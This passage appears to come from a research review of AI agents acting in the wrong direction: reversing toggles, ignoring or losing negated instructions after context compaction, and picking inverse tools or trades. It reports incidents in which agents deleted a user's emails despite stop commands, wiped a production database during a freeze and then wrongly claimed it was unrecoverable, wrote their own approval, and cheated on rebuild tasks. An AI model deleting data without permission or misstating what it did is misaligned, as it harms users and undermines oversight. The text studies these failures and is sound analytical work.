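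Alternatively, the agent may not compare the states at all, or may ignore the result. An experiment by Wu and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They put the toggle's true state in the prompt, so the agent no longer had to read it from the screen. Qwen-2-VL-72B's rate of needless clicks fell from 20.7 to 7.7 per cent, which suggests that it had often misread the state. But OS-Atlas-7B's rate fell only from 64.1 to 61.7 per cent, and AgentCPM-GUI-8B's also barely changed.

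Most of OS-Atlas-7B's needless clicks are therefore hard to describe as mode errors, since its prompt included the correct state. They look more like capture errors, in which a common response (here, clicking what the user named) replaces the right one. A clearer picture of the switch might help Qwen-2-VL-72B, but it would do little for a model that clicks regardless of the switch's state.

Instructing the agents to pay attention to the toggle's state had mixed results. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the instruction cut GPT-5's needless clicks from 36.1 to 15.0 per cent and its reversals from 3.0 to 1.2 per cent. GUI-R1-7B's reversals fell from 12.6 to 4.4 per cent, but AgentCPM-GUI-8B hardly improved, and Qwen-2-VL-72B's reversals rose from 6.3 to 7.9 per cent. Wu and colleagues conclude that "prompting offers no fundamental improvement", which is fair for Qwen-2-VL-72B and AgentCPM-GUI-8B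 but too harsh for GPT-5, although its rate of needless clicks was still high.

### Training agents to compare the states

To fix this, Wu and colleagues propose a training method called State-aware Reasoning (StaR). It teaches an agent to write out the toggle's current state, then the state the user wants, and then a decision based on whether the two match. The researchers trained four of the open models this way on the benchmark's training cases, along with ordinary phone tasks so that the models would keep their other skills.

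After training, the four models clicked needlessly in 2.5 to 3.7 per cent of cases and would have reversed the toggle in about 1 to 1.6 per cent, down from 11 to 29 per cent. Poorer aim cannot explain the fall in reversals, because all four models hit the toggle at least as often as before when they had to click. The models did become slightly too cautious, wrongly leaving the toggle alone in 4.2 to 5.5 per cent of the cases that needed a click, up from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. For most settings this error is preferable to a reversal, since an agent that wrongly stops leaves things as they were.

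Comparing the current state with the desired state seems to matter, not just the extra practice. When the researchers trained OS-Atlas-7B to state both, its reversal rate fell from 28.7 to 1.5 per cent. It fell only to 9.4 per cent when they left out the step of stating the current state, and to 9.9 per cent when they left out the step of stating the desired state.

Wu and colleagues also tested three of the trained models on 20 tasks on a simulated phone, where tapping a switch changed its state. After training, OS-Atlas-7B went from 2 successes to 11, AgentCPM-GUI-8B from 4 to 8.5 (half marks were possible) and UI-TARS-7B from 7 to 8. Only four of the 20 tasks began with the setting already right, and the published scores do not separate them from the rest. The live test therefore supports the claim that training helps agents operate switches, but provides little evidence about reversals.

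### Wrong labels and ageing models

The low error rates after training depend on labels that AI models produced. Wu and colleagues checked 200 toggles by hand and found that the labels gave the correct state for 91 per cent of them. They had expected about 94 or 95 per cent. In an earlier check, the two labelling models had been right 81 and 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the proportion of correct labels among those they agreed on would be

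0.81 × 0.80 / (0.81 × 0.80 + 0.19 × 0.20) ≈ 0.945.

The lower result may be chance, given a sample of 200, or the two models may tend to misread the same toggles.

An agent that read every toggle perfectly would match these labels only about 91 per cent of the time, but the trained models chose the labelled type of action in about 96 per cent of the test cases. They must have learned to repeat some of the labelling mistakes, which is unsurprising, since the labels in their training data came from the same two models. Where the label is wrong, the benchmark counts a reversal as a success. If 9 per cent of the labels are wrong, OS-Atlas-7B after training must have clicked needlessly in at least 4.8 per cent of the cases where the toggle was truly in the desired state, compared with the benchmark's figure of 3.5 per cent. The improvement from 64.1 per cent is still very large, but the remaining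 error is probably larger than reported.

Qwen-2-VL-72B, which had the best overall score of the untrained models (66.4 per cent), may also have had an unfair advantage. It helped to label the toggles, so the benchmark contains only those where its reading had already matched the label. The test cases are also not very varied, because 92 per cent come from a single dataset, Android in the Wild.

Another limit is that none of the models in the benchmark is newer than 2025. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) is a related test, but it also used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight agents had to set a control to an exact state with a single click or drag. The 2,209 cases covered toggles, sliders, date pickers and other controls. The best agent succeeded in 22.8 per cent of cases on average. Agents often found the control but missed the part of it that changes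 its state. Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose by 14.9 percentage points when another model marked the target area for it. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that many failures come from poor aim. The scores do not show how often an agent set a control to the opposite state.

The closest evidence for a newer model comes from *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on instructions that did not fit the screen, such as a request to click the red button when all the buttons were blue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stopped and reported the problem in 11.5 per cent of these cases, and GPT-5 did so in 1.1 per cent. When the researchers added a prompt to check first whether the instruction was possible, the rates rose to 42.2 and 48.4 per cent. They also saw agents mention the conflict in their reasoning and then click anyway, which is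 further evidence that reading the screen correctly does not guarantee a correct action.

These rates cannot stand in for reversal rates, because an impossible request differs from one that is already fulfilled. The difference can matter a lot: GPT-5 stopped correctly in 58.8 per cent of the already-fulfilled cases in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. In both tests, models had a strong tendency to act when they should have stopped, and GPT-5 did much better when prompted to check first. A current model might do much better on toggles, but showing this would require running it on the toggle benchmark, preferably with corrected labels.

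### Valves that a colleague has already changed

People can make what Swain and Guttmann call reversal errors for a similar reason. Their draft handbook for the NRC describes how workers in nuclear plants move valves out of their normal position for maintenance and later restore them. Sometimes an operator sets out to change a valve that a colleague has already changed, perhaps because of a mistake in the instructions. The operator strongly expects the valve to need changing, may not notice its actual position, and so moves it back to normal.

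They estimate its probability at 0.1 (range 0.01 to 0.5) if the colleague left no tag on the valve, and at 0.0001 (range 0.00005 to 0.001) if there is a tag. At the central values, a tag makes the error a thousand times less likely, and even at the closest ends of the ranges, ten times less likely.

The estimates also show why a rare lapse in tagging can matter. Swain and Guttmann put the chance that a worker forgets a required tag at 0.001. If an operator is about to change a valve that has already been changed, the chance that the tag is missing and the operator reverses the valve is 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The chance of a reversal when the tag is there is also 0.0001, so about half of all reversals would involve the one valve in a thousand that has no tag.

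The untagged estimate of 10 per cent is a judgement about nuclear plant operators, whereas Wu and colleagues counted clicks on phone screenshots, so it means little that the estimate falls within the 6 to 29 per cent they measured for untrained open models. The effect of a reminder is a more useful comparison. Wu and colleagues' prompts giving the toggle's true state served roughly the same purpose as a tag. They cut Qwen-2-VL-72B's reversals from 6.3 to 2.4 per cent, but OS-Atlas-7B's only from 28.7 to 28.2 per cent. Some agents did not act on the reminder, and a tag likewise protects a valve only if the worker acts on it.

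Tags can also hide an error. After an operator has moved a valve, a maintenance worker is supposed to check its position before starting work. Swain and Guttmann estimate a 0.5 chance that this worker fails to detect a reversal, because the worker sees a tag, expects the valve to be in the changed position, and doesn't check further. Even two tags would probably not arouse suspicion, since several jobs often require the same valve. The risk is lower for motor-operated valves, whose indicator lamps in the control room show the actual position. An agent acts like the worker who checks only the tag when it relies on its own note that it has already turned on the backup, instead of checking the backup itself.

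### Taking the user's word for it

The agent's information about a device may also come from the user, who can be wrong. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a failure called "trusting unverified user reports". A user describes a device's state imprecisely or ambiguously, and the agent accepts the description even though it has a diagnostic tool that could check it. The agent then continues troubleshooting or closes the case on that basis.

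Xie and colleagues found this failure by having one AI model play a customer while another repeatedly rewrote the customer's personality to make the agent fail more often. The rules required the customer to keep the original goal and the true facts of the task, so that the agent could still succeed. On telecom support tasks, GPT-5.4's average score fell from 81.5 per cent with the standard simulated customer to 56.2 per cent with the rewritten one. Human reviewers examined 150 of GPT-5.4's failures across five kinds of task. They judged that the customer had kept to the rules in 148 of them, and identified a specific agent error in 143.

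The researchers compared 139 pairs of runs in which GPT-5.4 completed a task with the standard customer but failed the same task with a difficult one. Two AI judges labelled the customer's behaviour and the agent's error. Agents often trusted an unverified report when the customer gave little information or didn't correct one of the agent's wrong assumptions.

This does not give a rate for wrong-direction actions, because the researchers chose pairs that ended in failure and did not count how many reversed a setting. But a reversal could follow. Suppose a customer says that mobile data is off when it is on, and the agent tells the customer to tap the switch. The agent has compared the states correctly and given the right instruction for the phone the customer described, but tapping the switch turns mobile data off. Calling the diagnostic tool first would have shown that the switch was already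 on.

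## Instructions not to act that are misread, ignored or lost

An agent can also act in the wrong direction by doing something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user writes "don't delete anything until I approve", and the agent deletes a folder. The model may have misread the negation and treated the message as a request to delete. It may have processed the instruction correctly and deleted the folder anyway. Or the instruction may no longer have been in the model's context when it made the tool call. In Reason's terms, these are close to a mistake, a slip and a lapse, respectively. Clearer wording might prevent a misreading, but it can't help if the instruction is no longer in context.

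### Whether the word "not" changes the answer

Researchers test for misreading with matched pairs, the same question or command with and without a negation. Kim, Koo and Lim point out in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* that a negated question alone is not enough, because a wrong answer may come from the negation or from ignorance of the subject. The earlier *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models were less sensitive to negation than smaller ones.

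Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, put 14 ethical dilemmas to 16 models. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with the statement that he should rob the store and, in separate runs, with the statement that he should not. A model that agrees with the first statement 25 per cent of the time should agree with the second 75 per cent. The table converts the published scores into percentage rates of agreement.

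| Models | Agreed that the person should act | Agreed that the person should not act | Second figure if the model were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Chinese commercial models | 37 | 79 | 63 |
| 8 US commercial models | 25 | 66 | 75 |
| 4 small open models | 24 | 23 | 76 |

The small open models rejected about three-quarters of the statements, with or without the word "not". Elkins and Chun count every rejection of "should not rob" as an endorsement of the robbery, so they report that these models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time. The result could mean that the models overlook "not" or that they tend to answer "disagree" to any proposal.

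The commercial models responded to the negation, but not consistently. The US group fell 9 points short of the consistent figure and the Chinese group overshot it by 16. By Elkins and Chun's definition any movement is an error, though they say the Chinese models moved in the correct direction. Those models' error is at least the safer one, since they opposed the action more strongly when the statement contained "not".

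The study also used a compound form, for example that the repairman should not save his daughter if doing so required a robbery. The small open models disagreed with such statements every time, and the US models 57 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about negation, because a model might disagree just to avoid abandoning the daughter. The compound form is also not a double negative such as "should not refuse". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) mentions that wording, but its larger audit of 23 models used the same four forms and did not test it.

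The larger audit scored models on a scale from 0 to 100. A model scores 0 if the wording makes no difference to how often it endorses an action, and 100 if it always endorses the action under one wording and never under another. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 in at least six of the seven subject areas, and the small open model OLMo 3 7B scored 100 in all seven. Step-by-step reasoning made some models more consistent, but not all.

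Newer models also have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" For the questions a model answered correctly in the first form, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the second. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 per cent. The six open models ranged from 37 to 71 per cent. These questions are odd, though, and a person might take the "not" for a typing error and answer "Madrid", so the rates may overstate how often models misread an ordinary prohibition.

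The pattern of failures may matter more for agents than the rates. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models and found that negation weakens the original answer and strengthens another of the same kind, such as Paris, but doesn't overturn an original answer that has enough support. If prohibitions on actions work the same way, they will fail most often when the forbidden action is the obvious next step, which would look like a capture error. This is an inference from quiz questions, as the researchers didn't ask any model to act.

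*Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured robots' actions in response to negated commands, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". A real robot controlled by the π0.5 model succeeded at 12.4 per cent of these tasks. The researchers then added a small trained component that changes how the model represents a negated command, without changing the part that generates movements. Success rose to 88.8 per cent, so the robot could already make the right movements and had failed because of how it processed the command.

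The remaining 87.6 per cent of the original model's attempts failed, but not all of them violated the instruction, because dropping the right object also counted as a failure. Li and colleagues had also trained the original model for these tasks only on affirmative commands. The experiment shows that a negation can fail to affect the action, but its rates are weak evidence about agents that run on general language models.

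### Prohibitions that remain in the prompt

A model can process a negation correctly and still give the wrong answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that open models that often failed on negated questions had internal components that handled the negation correctly, but later stages favoured a simple shortcut. Disabling those stages greatly improved accuracy. Similarly, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats a drop in the likelihood of a forbidden output as a sign that the model understood the negative instruction, even if the instruction does not prevent that output.

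A model that misreads a prohibition can look the same from outside as one that processes it and doesn't follow it. A test can at least ensure that the prohibition is present. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gave models 707 long instructions based on 50 real agent applications. The instructions averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, such as a ban on internet access or a list of permitted tools. No model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2 per cent of the instructions, and models almost never did so when an instruction was longer than 6,000 words.

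Qi and colleagues sorted 50 tool errors from each of four models (o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1) into four types. Using a prohibited tool and leaving out a required one were the main types, while wrong tool names and wrong arguments were less common. Because the sample contains only errors, it doesn't show how often a model uses a tool it was told not to use. The test also scores only the tool calls a model writes, not their consequences.

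These models had not lost the bans, which were in their prompts, but they may have misread or overlooked them. A further experiment shows one way this happens. Many constraints, such as "don't delete anything until I approve", apply only under a condition. The 15 models in the study satisfied 24 to 42 per cent of conditional constraints, compared with 46 to 60 per cent of plain ones. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that each of the four models had failed and removed the condition, so that the constraint always applied. In more than 30 per cent of cases the model then complied, which suggests that it had not recognised that the condition was met. In the rest it still broke the constraint. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

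An instruction can also drop out of an agent's context during a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classifies 290 reports of file misuse, including 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction and 28 in which the instruction had been lost this way.

### How a summary can lose an instruction

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is its context window, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a session gets too long for the window, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the session so far with a summary.

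*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compaction procedure. When the conversation fills a set share of the context window, typically 90 to 95 per cent, the harness asks the model to summarise its work. It then discards the conversation and starts a fresh context containing the developer's standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue. After that, the model has the user's instruction only if the summary repeats it. The model writes each later summary from the previous one and the work done since, so an instruction that one summary leaves out is missing from all later ones unless someone restates it.

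The result resembles a loss of activation, like that of the person at the open refrigerator. But that person knows that something is missing and may remember it, while a model working from a summary may have no sign of a gap and cannot recover an instruction that exists nowhere else. The person has also forgotten the goal, whereas compaction tends to keep the goal and drop the limits on it, so the agent carries on working. A closer counterpart to loss of activation would be an instruction that is still in a long context but no longer affects what the model does.

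Salle and colleagues measured this tendency in 44 real coding sessions. They used one AI model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another to judge whether the next summary kept them. The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, and the task can continue without the user's prohibitions. An agent can also reread its files to recover many facts about what it is building, but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

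Summaries can omit constraints even when the request asks for them. In a second test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, and the harness's request for a summary mentioned constraints that should persist. The first summary still omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Across all its summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. However, the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so the missing rules cannot explain why they began.

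In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lost instruction leads to a forbidden action. They built an inbox of 460 emails, asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with slightly different wording.

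No agent deleted emails before compaction, but agents did so afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of these (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8 per cent). In one of the 28 sessions, for example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The 100 sessions share only 20 summaries, so the percentages are less precise than they would be if each session had its own summary.

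Comparing behavior before and after compaction may also exaggerate the effect of compaction, because an agent nearer the end of the inbox may be more inclined to start deleting. A fairer comparison used the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction. Deletions then occurred in 13 sessions instead of 30, so losing the instruction seems to account for more than half of the sessions with deletions. In those 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails despite the repeated instruction. One agent wrote its own statement of approval and then acted on it. Another asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

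Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a sharper division in 1,323 runs with seven models. Agents broke a rule in 38 per cent of the runs where the summary had dropped it, and in none where the summary had kept it. That rate is close to the figure from the inbox. But the 13 sessions with a repeated instruction show that agents sometimes disobey a rule that is still in the context.

Estimates of how often summaries lose constraints vary widely. The summaries in Salle and colleagues' coding sessions kept about 81 per cent of all constraints, while the methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17 per cent on average. Wang and colleagues mostly inserted a single instruction at the start of a long, largely unrelated conversation and used smaller models to write most of the summaries. When the conversation was a tenth as long, some of the methods kept about 90 per cent. The rate depends on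 the model, the harness and the length of the session, so neither figure applies to agents in general.

Wang and colleagues also tried storing users' constraints separately from the summary. A small model checked each user message for lasting instructions and added them to a list, which the harness attached to the summary after compaction. The list retained 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. In multiple-choice tests of what the agent should do next, compliance rose from about 54 per cent to between 93 and 96 per cent.

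A summary can also keep a statement but reverse its meaning. No one seems to have counted reversed negations in machine-written clinical notes, but *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* measured a similar error in machine summaries of reports on clot-removal operations for stroke. Errors about which side a blood vessel was on made up 44.7 per cent of the hallucinations (statements that the original report did not support). One summary described a successful operation as unsuccessful. If a harness's summary made the same kind of error, "do not delete" could become "delete", and the agent would then act wrongly even though it followed its context correctly.

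### The OpenClaw email deletions

Wang and colleagues modelled their inbox experiment on an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly (2026), this worked for weeks on a test inbox, but the agent then deleted more than 200 emails from Yue's main inbox. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue says that the main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that the agent "lost my original instruction".

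The evidence supports the explanation that the agent lost the instruction. The same request had worked on a small inbox, and Wang and colleagues later reproduced the sequence of events under controlled conditions. But the diagnosis is Yue's own, and confirming it would require the summary the agent was working from. A conflicting instruction may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue told another user she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

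The agent kept running commands to delete emails after Yue told it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. The screenshot that Willison describes shows three messages a minute apart: "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The earlier compaction cannot have removed these messages, because they arrived after the deletions had begun. Either the model received them and did not follow them, or the harness did not pass them on while the agent was busy. The screenshot cannot show which, and the two faults would need different repairs.

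### The Replit database deletion

The Replit case of July 2025 is harder to diagnose. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with Replit's coding agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says that Lemkin had worked with it for nine days, told it to "freeze" the code, and returned to find the database gone. Lemkin announced the deletion on 18 July in a post that The Stack reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that the lost records covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

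Lemkin's explanation was that the agent "ignores all orders", which would mean that the model had the instruction not to act but did not follow it. The agent's admission that it acted without authorisation, reported by Fortune, supports this. But the agent was replying to a leading question from Lemkin, who, according to Tom's Hardware, asked whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze". A model that had lost the instruction could have learned about the freeze from that question and then confessed to breaking it.

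The agent's statements about the incident were also unreliable. It told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion, but Replit recovered the data. Its confession therefore adds little beyond the fact that it broke a prohibition, which is already clear from the deletion.

A misread or lost instruction could also explain the deletion. An agent told to freeze the code might not apply the instruction to a database, depending on how Lemkin phrased it. Compaction could also have removed the instruction during the nine days of work, although none of these accounts mentions compaction. Lemkin had apparently repeated the instruction, which makes a complete loss less likely, but only the model's context at the moment of the deletion could show which explanation is correct.

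A Replit agent working in development deleted data from the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this "should never be possible", according to Dhaka Stream. However the model interpreted the instruction, the platform was at fault because the freeze did not stop the agent's command from running.

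## Choosing the opposite tool, argument or trade

An agent can understand a request, know the current state and have no prohibition to remember, and still write the opposite tool call. The mistake is in a single choice between two tool names, two words, plus and minus, or true and false. Tool-use benchmarks rarely count this mistake separately, so most of the evidence comes from related errors, such as confusing similar tools or acting against the agent's own written reasoning.

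### Four places where a call can carry its direction

If a user writes "Give Maria access to the payroll folder", the correct call depends on how the developer built the tools. The table shows four invented designs, each with the correct call and its inverse.

| Where the direction sits | Correct call | Inverse call |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | `grant_access(user="maria", folder="payroll")` | `revoke_access(user="maria", folder="payroll")` |
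| An option | `change_access(user="maria", folder="payroll", action="grant")` | the same, with `action="revoke"` |
| A sign | `change_level(user="maria", folder="payroll", change=+1)` | the same, with `change=-1` |
| A negatively named flag | `set_access(user="maria", folder="payroll", disabled=false)` | the same, with `disabled=true` |

All eight calls are valid, and each inverse has the right person and the right folder.

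A model writes a tool call from left to right, starting with the tool's name. If the name contains the direction, the model has already chosen between granting and revoking access when it writes the arguments, Maria and the payroll folder. Those arguments fit either tool, so nothing later in the call shows that the model chose the wrong one.

When an option in a single tool sets the direction, the model still has to pick between two words that the tool accepts equally. Trading tools often have a field such as "side" that takes "buy" or "sell". If the field is optional and has a default, leaving it out also sets the direction.

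A sign is a single character, and its meaning depends on a convention that the user's words may not reveal. In one payment system, +100 might mean that $100 enters the customer's account. In another, it might mean that the business charges the customer $100, so a refund has to be −100. An agent can understand "refund Maria $100" and still send the wrong sign because it has assumed the other convention. A model can also turn a reduction into an increase by dropping a minus sign, although dropping a plus sign changes nothing.

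The negatively named flag adds a step of reasoning. The request is affirmative, but the correct value is "false", because giving Maria access means not disabling it. A model that skips this step and matches "give" with "true" will lock Maria out. This error resembles the failures with negated questions, where models kept their original answer when it had strong support. A reasonable hypothesis is that this design causes more errors than the other three, but nobody seems to have compared all four on the same requests.

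### Two explanations that predict different errors

Inverse pairs could produce description errors, in which the intention is too loosely specified to distinguish two similar actions. "Grant access" and "revoke access" concern the same people and folders, take the same arguments and probably have descriptions that differ by a word or two. If the model internally represents the task only as "change Maria's access to payroll", both tools fit it.

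A capture error, by contrast, could occur if models have seen far more examples of granting access than of revoking it. A model might then choose the granting tool even when the request clearly asks it to revoke access.

Comparing error rates in each direction would help to tell these explanations apart. If similarity alone causes the errors, the agent should revoke when asked to grant about as often as it grants when asked to revoke. If the common tool is capturing the choice, nearly all the errors should occur on requests for the rare one. Raw counts would mislead because the two requests aren't equally common. For example, if an agent receives 900 requests to grant and 100 to revoke, and gets 1 per cent of each wrong, it will make nine wrong revocations and one wrong grant, which looks like a bias towards revoking even though the error rates are equal.

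Published error counts for function calling, the technical name for writing tool calls, do not allow this comparison. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) uses the seven types of tool error from an earlier study, ToolScan, which include wrong argument values, invented function names and repeated calls, but not the choice of an opposite tool or value. It reports that leading models are comparatively good at choosing a function for a single request, but much worse when they must track state over several turns. This suggests that a current model would rarely get the bare request about Maria wrong, and that the risk is greater midway through a long task.

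Having to choose between tools also made little difference to the open model watt-tool-70B in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026). It made correct calls to Python tools 97.5 per cent of the time when it had one tool, and 96.0 per cent when it had to select one from several. The study found that most of the models it tested consistently produced wrong argument values, a category that would include "sell" instead of "buy", but also a misspelt name or a wrong date.

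Agents choose the wrong tool more often on harder tests. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) reports wrong-tool errors at 8.0 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, 24.1 per cent for Grok-4, and above 30 per cent for two open models specialised in tool use. Gemini also refused more often (24.6 per cent, compared with 3.7 for Grok-4), so some of its advantage may come from declining when unsure. As with the toggles, wrongly doing nothing is safer than taking the wrong action.

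Some scoring schemes would split an opposite call into two smaller errors. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) sorts selection errors into invented tools, missing tools and extra tools. An agent that revoked access instead of granting it would presumably have missed one required tool and called one extra. If so, there can be no more opposite calls than extra calls, which made up 2 to 15 per cent of the selection errors in nine open models. Most of those extra calls were probably other kinds of mistake.

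### Tests with similar tools

A few studies of confusion between tools come closer to covering inverse pairs. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini sorted the selection errors of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, into three types. Llama either invented a nonexistent tool, confused two tools with similar functions (such as sending a text message instead of an email), or chose a functionally unrelated tool because it had not understood the request. The paper's example of the third type is an agent that is asked to delete a user account and selects "create_user" or "list_products".

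This is the clearest mention of an opposite tool in these studies, but the classification is debatable. Calling "create_user" is a very different error from calling "list_products". Creating a user is the inverse of deleting one, and the two tools share the word "user" and probably some of their arguments. A model could understand that the request concerned a user account and get only the direction wrong. Norman would have called that a description error, whereas the study classifies it as a failure of comprehension. The example illustrates a definition and is not a logged error, and the study does not count how often models chose an opposite tool.

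*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026) combines both proposed causes in one test. It adds distractor tools whose names closely resemble those of tools that models know well, and whose descriptions partly overlap with the correct tool's. For instance, it places a tool that forecasts an exchange rate beside the familiar one that looks it up. The similarity could cause a description error and the familiarity a capture error, so a wrong choice would not show which was responsible. The rules for making distractors also require similarity but not opposition, so an agent that fetched a forecast instead of today's rate would have the wrong information without having reversed anything.

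Models can also favour a tool for reasons unrelated to the task. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) offered models two identical tools and added a sentence to one tool's description, calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and recommending its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Neither choice could be an error, since the tools were identical. It is unknown whether such a sentence could also lead a model to choose "grant" when asked to revoke, and a request that clearly favours one tool might easily outweigh the added sentence.

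### When the most frequent action wins

The nearest measured counterpart to a capture error comes from a simple gambling task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a text description of a room with coloured buttons, each with a different average reward. The prompt listed the previous presses and their rewards, and the model had to choose the next button. To test the effect of repetition, the researchers wrote artificial histories of random presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times.

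The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when its reward was low. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14 per cent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to continue text, because the most natural way to continue a list of one repeated action is to repeat it again. Further training with rewards reduced the bias in the smallest model. After short runs of repetition (up to ten), it chose the most frequent button 35 per cent of the time, down from 70, but the rate stayed high after long runs.

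An agent working through a list of permissions could face a similar history. If it has granted access to 40 people in a row and must revoke the next person's access, its context contains 40 examples of the wrong tool. A small model might well continue the pattern. But this extrapolates from a game in which the model received no instruction about which button to press, and the result for the 27-billion-parameter model suggests that the effect shrinks with size. The experiment also varied how often an action appeared in the prompt, whereas capture in language models is usually attributed to how often the action appeared in training, which is much harder to manipulate.

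### Trading against one's own information

Buying and selling are opposites, and one experiment has counted how often language models and people choose the wrong one. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a 2009 laboratory study of 32 finance professionals in London, using language models in place of the people. Seung Jung Lee, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, presented the results at a conference in June 2026.

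In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. A trader may receive a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time. A white signal suggests the asset is worth 100, and a blue signal suggests it is worth 0. At the starting price, a trader who sees white should value the asset at 70 and buy, and one who sees blue should value it at 30 and sell. Both trades have an expected profit of 20, and the reverse trades have an expected loss of 20.

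Hansen and Lee ran four sessions with each of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each session had eight traders and eight rounds. Traders had to say in advance what they would do for each colour, and the computer carried out one trader's decision per round. Hansen and Lee classed a pair of decisions as an "error" if the trader would sell on the good signal and buy on the bad one.

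The professionals made such errors in 3.4 per cent of their decisions when everyone knew there was news about the asset, and in 0.5 per cent when the price-setter was unsure. (One of Lee's slides gives the lower figure as 0.05.) The models made none in either version, or in a third version where the price never moved.

A model with a measured error rate of zero may still sometimes invert a trade. Each model made at most 256 pairs of decisions in each version (eight traders, eight rounds and four sessions). Even if the pairs were independent, a model with a true error rate of 1.2 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 256. Small changes to the prompt also produced a few errors. When the researchers told the models to act as a "robo-advisor", the error rate in the version with an unsure price-setter was 0.68 per cent.

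Changing the colours had a much larger effect. With green as the good signal and red as the bad, the models still made no errors. Hansen and Lee then swapped them, so that red meant the asset was probably worth 100. The rules stated this, but it contradicted the usual meaning of the colours in finance. The table gives the percentage of errors with the swapped colours.

| Version of the game | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B | Nova Pro | Average |
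|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News certain | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 25.2 |
| Price-setter unsure | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |
| Price fixed | 100 | 6.3 | 0 | 0 | 26.6 |

Claude 3.5 inverted every pair and the other three models almost none, so the average of about 25 per cent describes none of them. The result resembles those of the experiments with unconventional knobs and levers, except that no group of people in those experiments erred every time. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, mostly followed the stated rule, and Hansen and Lee suggest that better models may reduce the problem. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

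The "error" category also misses half-inversions. If a trader would buy on both signals, one of the two trades goes against the signal, but Hansen and Lee count the pair as "cascade trading". In the version with certain news, where following the signal is always right, Llama 3 made the same trade on both colours in 26.6 per cent of cases after the swap, and in none when green was good. The professionals did so in 19 per cent of cases in that version, though some of them may have been deliberately following or opposing the market.

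### Why an inverted trade does not reveal its cause

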